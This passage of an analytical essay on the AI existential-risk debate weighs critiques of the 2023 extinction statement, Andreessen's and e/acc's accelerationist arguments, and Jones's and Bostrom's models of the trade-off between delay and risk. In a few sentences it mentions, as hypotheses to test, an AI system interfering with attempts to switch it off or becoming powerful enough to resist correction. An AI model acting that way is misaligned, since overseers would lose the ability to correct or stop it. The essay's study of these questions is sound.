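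If Gebru and Torres are right, companies should stop trying to build AGI, a far bigger demand than anything in the extinction statement. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with Gebru, also co-wrote a paper opposing AGI as a goal. In it, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the emphasis on AGI is bad for research.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

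Nature's editors made this charge in a June 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. They called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for action on actual risks.

The best reply is that attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. A committee of the House of Lords told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of extinction distract them, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. These cases show that policymakers did not forget present harms, though they might have done more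 about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity's survival, so reducing those harms would help with both. But Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from a dataset, for instance, may do nothing to keep a future system under control.

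Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, others saw five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

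Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no figure.

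| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remains statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. The drop of 0.42 is the one sign of distraction, and it narrowly misses significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and asked each person to rate every statement, whereas the second asked each person to rate one chosen at random. The third study's coefficient and *P* value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact. A small drop is possible, but one as large as in the second study is unlikely. People in the third study also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines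 they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. By 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already heard warnings of extinction. The scales also let people rate everything as serious, whereas a legislature that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. The experiments included no legislators, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how anyone allocated research money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention among the questions the experiments leave open. Answering those would require comparing hearings, laws and grants in places where extinction warnings received more or less attention. Hoes told the University of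 Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the title of her paper with Gilardi.

### Whether the warning advertises the product

A company that warns its technology could end the world is also telling investors that the technology is extremely powerful. Gebru and colleagues had already complained that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do. Nature's editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment and a race between nations.

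Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. They also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. That comparison is imperfect because the danger of cigarettes doesn't make them more useful, while an AI system that could outwit humanity could presumably also do a lot of profitable work.

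The list of signatories is better evidence. Hinton had resigned from Google, and many of the professors who signed had no AI product to sell. Meta had one, but its leaders didn't sign. Some executives may well have enjoyed the publicity, but that can't explain why the others signed. A commercial motive also wouldn't make the warning false. Models have become far more capable since 2023, so the signatories' expectations of powerful AI look less like salesmanship now, although capability alone doesn't show that extinction is likely.

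### Whether the warning invites regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules benefit the firms they are meant to restrain. The standard example is a licence. If it costs $10 million, a company with annual revenue of $1 billion would spend 1% of that revenue on it, while a company with revenue of $10 million would spend a full year's revenue. The large company can support the rule and appear responsible, knowing that the smaller one may be forced out of the market. Andreessen soon published his own version of this accusation.

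The critics could point to Altman's support for government licences for the makers of large, cutting-edge models, which Roose reported. Altman had also called for regulation before the Senate that month, and he, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden to discuss regulation. Meta's absence fits this charge better than the advertising one, because a company that gives its models away has more reason to fear licensing.

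In the signatories' defence, they did not endorse licences or any other rule, and many would gain nothing from one. A licence required only for frontier models would fall mainly on the companies whose heads were asking for it, while a small firm building an app on another company's model wouldn't need one. How far this answers the charge depends on where regulators set the threshold, and a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay for a licence.

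The statement's lack of a policy also left the signatories who could meet the president in the best position to propose one. This is more a reason to let other people help write the rules, as Gebru and colleagues had asked, than a reason to have no rules. It also helps to check whether a proposed rule would affect what its supporters already sell. A duty to disclose training data and model designs would have affected OpenAI immediately, because it had kept those details of GPT-4 secret, while a licence that applied only to later, more powerful models would not have.

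## The case for rapid progress, 2022 to 2023

On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay in favour of building AI as fast as possible. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

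### The argument of the June essay

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) starts from the claim that intelligence improves almost everything. It argues that smarter people do better at school and at work and live longer, and that human intelligence, which gave us science and medicine, can be augmented by AI. It predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist will have a collaborator, and generals with AI advisers will make fewer deadly mistakes.

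The research Andreessen relies on compares people with one another. A smarter person is more likely to get the best job, but then someone else doesn't get it, so the research can't show that everyone gains when intelligence becomes widely available. The history of technology supports him better, though he exaggerates it. He writes that living standards have risen about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. If an ancient farmer lived on the equivalent of $1 a day, people today would each have to live on more than $3.6 million a year. His argument would work just as well with a much smaller rise. The literary critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, agrees that living standards rose enormously but points out that Andreessen leaves out the weapons that the same intelligence produced. Jacobs also doubts that better advice would make wars less bloody, because leaders who start them often want to kill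 a lot of people.

Andreessen's second claim is that AI has no wants of its own. He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He calls the idea that it might decide to kill us a "category error". This is a good reply to anyone who expects computers to start hating people, but it doesn't address the mechanism that Stuart Russell and his colleagues had described, which requires only a system that picks whichever actions best achieve its target. A chess program, for example, will take an opponent's queen without wanting to win in any human sense. Jacobs adds that Andreessen promises an "infinitely compassionate" tutor and then, a few pages later, insists that AI is only code. Some chatbots had also invented court rulings, which nobody designed them to do, so people control AI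 less completely than Andreessen suggests. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he objects to Andreessen's reasoning rather than his conclusion.

Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what would falsify the predictions of disaster and how anyone would know that danger was near. The pause letter had a similar problem defining "more powerful than GPT-4". Still, researchers can test parts of the predictions, for instance by checking whether a model interferes with attempts to switch it off.

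Andreessen then argues that people have always panicked about new technology, including electric light, cars and radio. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms. Jacobs objects that the archive omits people who predicted harm correctly. Without them, we can't work out what share of past warnings came true, which we'd need to know to decide how far to discount a new one. Andreessen concedes that a panic can contain a legitimate concern, so even by his own account, the history can't settle whether the panic about AI does.

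Andreessen uses an economic theory about American alcohol prohibition to explain who benefits from panic about AI. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" supported the ban because they made money selling illegal drink. In his version, the bootleggers are company heads who hope regulation will protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He adds that anyone paid a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too, and that the true believers resemble an apocalyptic cult. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, though that alone doesn't show that the law caused their growth.

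The theory applies to Andreessen too, since his firm profits if AI companies escape regulation. Jacobs also followed the link behind one of the accusations that academics take money to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern. Andreessen admits that exposing motives isn't enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits, but much of his answer on extinction is the comparison with cults.

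Andreessen takes the risk of China dominating AI most seriously. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and plans to export that system through its 5G networks and foreign loans. He proposes Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." A month later, according to Fortune, he said that once somebody mentioned China, officials in Washington would suddenly agree that American technology companies had to succeed. He also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, but he doesn't explain how to keep it from Chinese companies, which can download it as easily as American ones.

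### His answers on jobs, inequality and misuse

Andreessen accuses people who fear mass unemployment of the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. When a machine makes something more cheaply, he argues, its price falls, and customers spend what they save on other things, which somebody has to produce. Workers who use the machine also become more productive, so employers compete for them and wages rise. He says that by late 2019, after two decades of warnings about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever, and he concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

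Jacobs replies that technology obviously destroys jobs, since hardly anyone tends a loom today. It makes other jobs possible, but they may be less satisfying. Andreessen also writes that if machines replaced all human labour, prices would fall almost to zero and consumers' spending power would soar. But most people get their spending power from wages. If nobody needed their labour, they could buy even cheap goods only if they owned part of the machines or somebody gave them money.

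Andreessen's answer on jobs therefore depends on his answer on inequality, which is that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper cars, and companies already offered advanced chatbots for free. This explains well why billions of people will be able to use AI, but not who will own it. In his own example, Elon Musk sold cars to an ever wider market and became the richest man in the world.

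Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks a ban would be hopeless because AI is "math and code", unlike a rare material such as plutonium. That argument is stronger for small models than for frontier ones, which developers train on thousands of specialised chips. He would instead rely on existing law, which already forbids theft and bioweapons, and on using AI for defence. The law works reasonably well against bank fraud, where the police can catch the thief and the bank can repay the customer. But a conviction would come too late after the release of an engineered virus, so nearly everything would depend on having the defence ready first. Jacobs wonders who would build that defence, given how much Andreessen distrusts government. Andreessen does call on governments to work with companies on defence, though, and opposes the state only as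 a regulator.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen widened his case that October. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) covers energy, population and markets as well as AI, and it reads like a creed. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, counted "We believe" 113 times in 5,200 words, with line breaks like those of a poem. Andreessen brings "the good news", denounces enemies, invites the reader to join, and ends with a list of "patron saints" whose work he offers in place of citations. One is the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, and Andreessen adapts a passage from his Futurist Manifesto of 1909, replacing "poetry" with "technology". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, complained that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees.

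Andreessen names three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so in his view faster technological progress would be the way to get more of everything good.

In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, a post on his economics blog, Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto but did not go as far as it did. Smith thinks technology usually makes life better because it gives people more choices. He uses economic output as a rough measure of those choices, though he notes that it leaves out leisure and inequality. He also allows for serious exceptions, since the Soviet Union invented important technologies while impoverishing its people, and human expansion has been a disaster for most other animals.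 Smith calls China's use of cameras and networks to watch its citizens a "stern challenge" to his optimism, whereas Andreessen had treated the same surveillance as a reason to go faster.

Andreessen next argues that markets are a "discovery machine". Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that knowledge of what people need and what things cost is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices gather that knowledge, but a central planner cannot. He also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic".

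Smith draws the opposite lesson from the fact that innovators capture so little. Suppose a discovery would cost $5 million and be worth $100 million to society. An inventor who keeps 2% of that value earns $2 million and loses $3 million, so a private investor won't fund it. Markets will therefore produce too little innovation unless somebody else adds money, and Smith points to government support for the internet, the human genome and Covid vaccines. Conversely, a company whose product endangers people who never bought it may build too much, because it doesn't bear all of the harm. Hayek's argument is a strong one against central planning, but it doesn't show that prices account for this kind of danger.

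In the most quoted passage, on medicine and accidents, Andreessen says he believes AI could prevent many common causes of death, so any slowdown "will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The premise is reasonable, since people will die waiting for a cure that arrives five years late. The word "murder" is harder to defend, because by that standard an investor who backed a photo-sharing app instead of a medical one would be guilty of it. He also considers only the deaths from going too slowly. Whether a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents also depends on how many people would die from going too fast, and Andreessen estimates neither number.

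He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. These include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and universities detached from the real world. He is harshest about the precautionary principle, which he says would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. That is probably true of its strictest form, under which an inventor must prove that nothing will go wrong. A milder version, which asks only for precautions in proportion to the possible damage, would have allowed the use of fire.

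Smith agrees about the enemies who want to end growth but would take several others off the list, including monopoly, bureaucracy and sustainability. Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor, belonged to a monopoly, and Google's dominance paid for research behind generative AI. An American environmental law lets private citizens delay a project in court for years even if it meets every environmental standard. Smith thinks the remedy is a better bureaucracy, with more competent officials who can approve such projects quickly. He defends sustainability with the story of a small band of people living off fruit trees. They learn to cook the seeds, eat better for a while, and then run out of trees. They could give up cooked seeds, but learning to plant some of the seeds would be better.

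### Whether the optimism is a political project

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says its adherents are not utopians. Meyer (2023) rejected both statements in the title of his article, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, also called the manifesto political in a reply to Smith.

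Smith had distinguished two questions about technology: whether there is much left to discover, and whether discoveries will improve life. A passive optimist thinks things will go well whatever people do, while an active optimist thinks they will go well only if people choose the right policies. Smith is mostly an active optimist on both questions. He credits labour laws with making factory work tolerable and consumer protection with making cars and air travel safe.

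Karpf agrees with nearly all of this and concludes that Smith is really a pragmatist. Karpf expects generative AI to do harm in the near term, but he thinks a pessimist and an optimist can work together if both care about choosing good policies. Andreessen believes that technology and markets will improve everyone's life as long as regulators and critics stay out of the way. Karpf sees this as a political project to protect investors and entrepreneurs "from democratic accountability", and it reminds him of the libertarian technology writing of the 1990s.

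His example was a Cruise driverless car that hit a pedestrian in California that October and drove on for another 20 feet. Cruise lied to regulators about the collision, according to Karpf, and the state ordered the company off the roads. Karpf thinks the regulators were right, although they would be wrong if slowing AI were a form of murder. He expects Smith would agree with him, because the public won't accept driverless cars from companies that lie about accidents. If he is right about the public, enforcement might even bring the technology into use sooner.

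One of Karpf's readers, who had worked in chemical manufacturing, described something similar. The United States issued new safety rules in the early 1990s after disasters such as the one at Bhopal in India. The reader first thought the rules would make production almost impossible, but later decided that they had made him and his colleagues better engineers. One engineer's experience can't establish that regulation generally helps, and Smith's example of the environmental law shows that some rules do stop useful projects. But the engineer's experience does count against the manifesto's habit of treating regulation and progress as opposites.

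Andreessen's firm has since given Karpf more evidence. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* says the firm built a "policy and political program" to stand up for entrepreneurs, and argues that most regulation hurts small companies more than large ones with lawyers and lobbyists. This openly political aim makes the manifesto's claim to be unpolitical hard to believe, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Andreessen also says he loves free debate, but the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* records that he blocked the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments.

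### Effective accelerationism and human survival

The first two patron saints on Andreessen's list are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023) reports that Forbes reporters identified "Beff Jezos" in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. Verdon had announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* praises e/acc as an overdue corrective to Silicon Valley's gloom. In a March 2023 online discussion, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023; "pmarca" is Andreessen's username), Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

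Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave their reasons for supporting rapid progress in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short notes published that July. The list begins with physics.

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures usable energy and turns it into entropy, which is roughly energy spread out as useless heat. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better.
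2. Life is one such arrangement, and it replicates because more organisms use more energy. Intelligence helps living things find that energy.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The physics comes from work by Jeremy England on what he calls dissipative adaptation. In simplified form, the relevant result compares a change from state A to state B with the same change run backwards:

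P(A→B) / P(B→A) = e<sup>Q/kT</sup>

Here *Q* is the heat released, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant. If a change releases 10*kT* of heat, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This is why burnt paper doesn't turn back into fresh paper. But the formula compares a change only with its own reversal. To compare the likelihood of two different futures, one would also need to know how fast each path runs, which the formula doesn't give. Using up energy quickly also doesn't require intelligence. A wildfire releases a forest's stored energy far faster than the animals living there could.

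Even if the physics did favour intelligent civilisations, that wouldn't mean people ought to help. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer but declines because the universe favours returning the patient's nutrients to the soil. Some e/acc supporters answer that nobody can win a fight against the universe, according to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. That reply undermines the movement, because if the outcome is inevitable, nobody needs to accelerate it, and if people can change it, they need some other reason to prefer one outcome.

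The notes contain a better argument, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Fisher's theorem in biology states that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Jezos and bayeslord infer that society should allow many experiments, and that regulators who impose one approach slow down learning. They add that no regulator can understand a complex society well enough to steer it, which resembles Andreessen's use of Hayek. The argument works well for restaurants or software, where a bad idea fails and the others survive. But selection can't correct an experiment that kills the whole population, which is what the signatories of the extinction statement feared.

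The founders differ sharply from Andreessen on human survival. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. Some of them, including Jezos, call themselves post-humanists, and they expect consciousness to need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Andreessen also wants to settle other planets, but with people. He thinks the earth alone could easily hold 50 billion people, and he says the combination of markets and technology may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He names the founders as patron saints without mentioning the disagreement.

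Some critics conclude that e/acc would accept human extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, calls this a smear and reports that Jezos doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. But the lower value of such a world doesn't make it less likely. In their notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord also argue that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and even if they are right, the conscious minds that prevail might not be human.

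According to the same commenter, the real disagreement is over whether markets make AI safe. Customers prefer products that serve them, so companies have a reason to build AI that does what people want. This incentive should remove faults that customers notice before they buy, but it protects much less against a fault that appears only once a system is powerful enough to resist correction.

### Restatements since 2023

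Andreessen has continued to argue for rapid progress. On a podcast in 2025, he said it was an economic fallacy to think that AI could be hugely productive and still leave people with nothing (Fortune, 2025). His firm republished its podcast episode about the manifesto on 1 January 2026. In a16z's *American Dynamism*, he argues that the main obstacles to progress are now institutional, such as regulation and limits on infrastructure.

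The fullest restatement concerns jobs. George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, cites Andreessen's earlier writing and says it was time for a refresh. David George, a partner at the firm, accepts that the price of thinking is collapsing. He expects people to respond by doing more of it, much as cheap fossil fuels led to plastics as well as cheaper heating. His examples are historical:

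- About a third of American workers farmed in the early twentieth century, compared with about 2% in 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals.
- Spreadsheets cost the United States about a million bookkeeping jobs, while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million.
- Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but their average pay has risen from 87% to 99% of the average for all workers.

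These cases show that an economy can lose many jobs in one occupation without lasting mass unemployment. They are weaker evidence of how the people who lost those jobs fared. A bookkeeper doesn't automatically become a financial analyst, and average pay in travel agencies would also rise if the worst-paid agents left. In a reply that May, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) objected that earlier gains in wealth had not been shared, so people had never been able to live on 15 hours of work a week.

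George also relies on recent data, and Lichtenberg (2026) lists some of the studies in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. In surveys that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta analysed, more than 90% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment over three years. The main exception is a Stanford finding that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release. George replies that entry-level jobs grew where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. The studies are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by early 2026, but not of what more capable systems will do. George concedes in a footnote that firms lean towards expecting job losses.

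The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks the historical comparison fails if companies build artificial general intelligence, because labour would become "optional for the economy". Farm workers could move to offices because tractors couldn't do office work, but an AI system that can do every existing job may also be able to do the new ones.

In the manifesto, Andreessen answers this with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. He says it guarantees high employment at any level of technology. But the work need not pay a living wage. Suppose an AI system can do anything a person does in a day for 50 cents of computing power. No employer will then pay the person more than 50 cents a day, except where customers insist on dealing with a human.

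George makes a more modest claim than Andreessen did in 2023. He writes that some jobs will disappear, that there will be "painful transitions", and that workers deserve help with retraining. Lichtenberg points out that the risks of error are unequal. If George is right, workers will eventually find new roles, as they have before, but if he is wrong and governments have believed him, millions of people will depend on unemployment and retraining programmes not designed for them.

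## Whether delay costs more lives than it saves

A short calculation can test Andreessen's claim that slowing AI "will cost lives". Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have built more complex models of the choice between speed and delay.

### The break-even point for a year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That comes to 62 million a year among about 8.2 billion people. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a fraction *f* of these deaths, and that slowing it by a year postpones this benefit by a year. The delay then costs 62 million × *f* lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of extinction by Δ, it saves 8.2 billion × Δ lives on average. The two are equal when

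Δ = (62 million / 8.2 billion) × *f* ≈ 0.76 × *f* percentage points

If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6.2 million deaths that it would have prevented. The delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.076 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would lose 62 million lives and would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.76 points, or about 1 in 130, to save as many. A year's delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore save more lives than it lost even if AI would prevent every death, but one that lowered it from 1% to 0.9% would do so only if AI would prevent less than about 13% of deaths.

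Even if the share of deaths that AI prevents rises gradually from zero to *f* as cures arrive, a year's delay postpones the whole increase by a year, and the additional deaths still add up to *f* times one year's deaths.

The calculation also assumes that all deaths are equally bad, although many of the people who die each year are old and extinction would also kill every child. If the people AI saved gained 10 years each, and the average victim of extinction lost 40, the delay would need to cut the risk by only a quarter as much. This correction mostly disappears if AI can stop ageing, because an old person would then gain about as many years as a child.

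The fraction *f* should also include only the deaths that the delayed systems would have prevented, since people could still use existing models to look for drugs during a pause in training larger ones. More importantly, the delay saves lives only if it makes AI safer. If laboratories do no useful safety work in the extra year, or a more careless rival takes the lead, the delay causes deaths without preventing any.

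### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The calculation above leaves out wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asked how long a society should run a technology that makes people richer but might kill them all. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. He deliberately chose a growth rate that favors AI, since American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. He calls his values for the extinction risk "completely made up".

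If society runs AI for *T* years, it survives with probability e<sup>−δT</sup>, and consumption per person grows from 1 to *c* = e<sup>gT</sup>. The best *T* gives the highest value of

e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(*c*)

where u(*c*) is the utility, or wellbeing, of a person who consumes *c*, and death counts as zero. Running AI a little longer costs δ × u(*c*), because everyone might die. It gains *g* × *c* × u′(*c*), where u′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

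u(*c*) / (*c* × u′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

In Jones's model, society should stop running AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the annual growth rate under AI divided by the annual risk of extinction. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a typical person consumes around $40,000 a year. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio is 10, so society should run AI until growth has raised the value of a year of life from 6 to 10.

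How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, which economists describe with a risk-aversion parameter, γ.

- With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Utility is 6 + ln *c*, and since *c* × u′(*c*) = 1, the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, which makes people about 55 times richer. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about one in three.
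- With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It equals 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* = 11/7. People are then 57% richer, after only 4.5 years and a 4% chance of extinction.

If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, *g*/δ would be 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run AI at all under either assumption. Jones made up the 1% figure, and doubling it cuts the recommended time running AI from 40 years to zero.

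Jones's second model adds the possibility that medical advances from AI could lower mortality. Society now decides once whether to adopt AI, and the entire risk of extinction comes at adoption. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting if AI leaves mortality at 1% a year and if it halves mortality, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
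|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise a person's utility only from 6 to 7, so it can't justify much risk. Extra years of life have no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and annual mortality of 1% brings the total discount rate to 2%. Halving mortality lowers that rate to 1.5%, which makes a life with constant yearly utility worth 2/1.5, or 4/3, times as much. With that gain alone, a society would break even at a 25% risk of extinction, since 3/4 × 4/3 = 1. Adding faster growth raises the break-even risk to 29%.

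Andreessen's medical argument is therefore much stronger than his argument from prosperity, at least for anyone who thinks that extra money matters much less as people get richer. Jones's 29% comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it is not an argument against a delay. He notes that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the original results. With the code corrected, a pause was best in some cases.

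Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each individual's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, because if a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could rebuild and have children.

### Bostrom on future people and on people now alive

How bad extinction would be depends on whether people who don't yet exist count. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted them and argued that each year of delay in settling space forgoes a vast number of lives worth living. He still concluded that a utilitarian should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

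A delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would destroy. If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose roughly a billionth of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years. If only people now alive count, and AI could prevent every death, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 16 months.

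In 2003 Bostrom wrote that utilitarians who take a "person-affecting" view, by which he means one that considers only the interests of people who already exist, should accept a modified version of his conclusion. He works out what follows from that view in his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People*.

Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The average person now alive can expect about 40 more years. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people gain years on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below 97%. If it added only 20 years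 to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

Like Jones's second model, this compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. The table shows the wait that gives people the longest expected life, depending on the initial risk and on how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year.

| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
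|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast. The longest delays are best when the risk is high and research makes slow but real progress.

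Some of these waits are too short because of how Bostrom models death. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Across 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. Most people's deaths are decades away, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies.

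Correcting the mortality rate can change the best wait a lot. In Bostrom's formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*), where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are annual mortality before and after the launch and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, people should launch at a risk of about 19% using Bostrom's mortality rate, but about 6% using the actual rate of 0.76%. Starting from a risk of 20%, this lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because mortality will rise as the people now alive grow older, but it is much closer to the right answer than 8 months.

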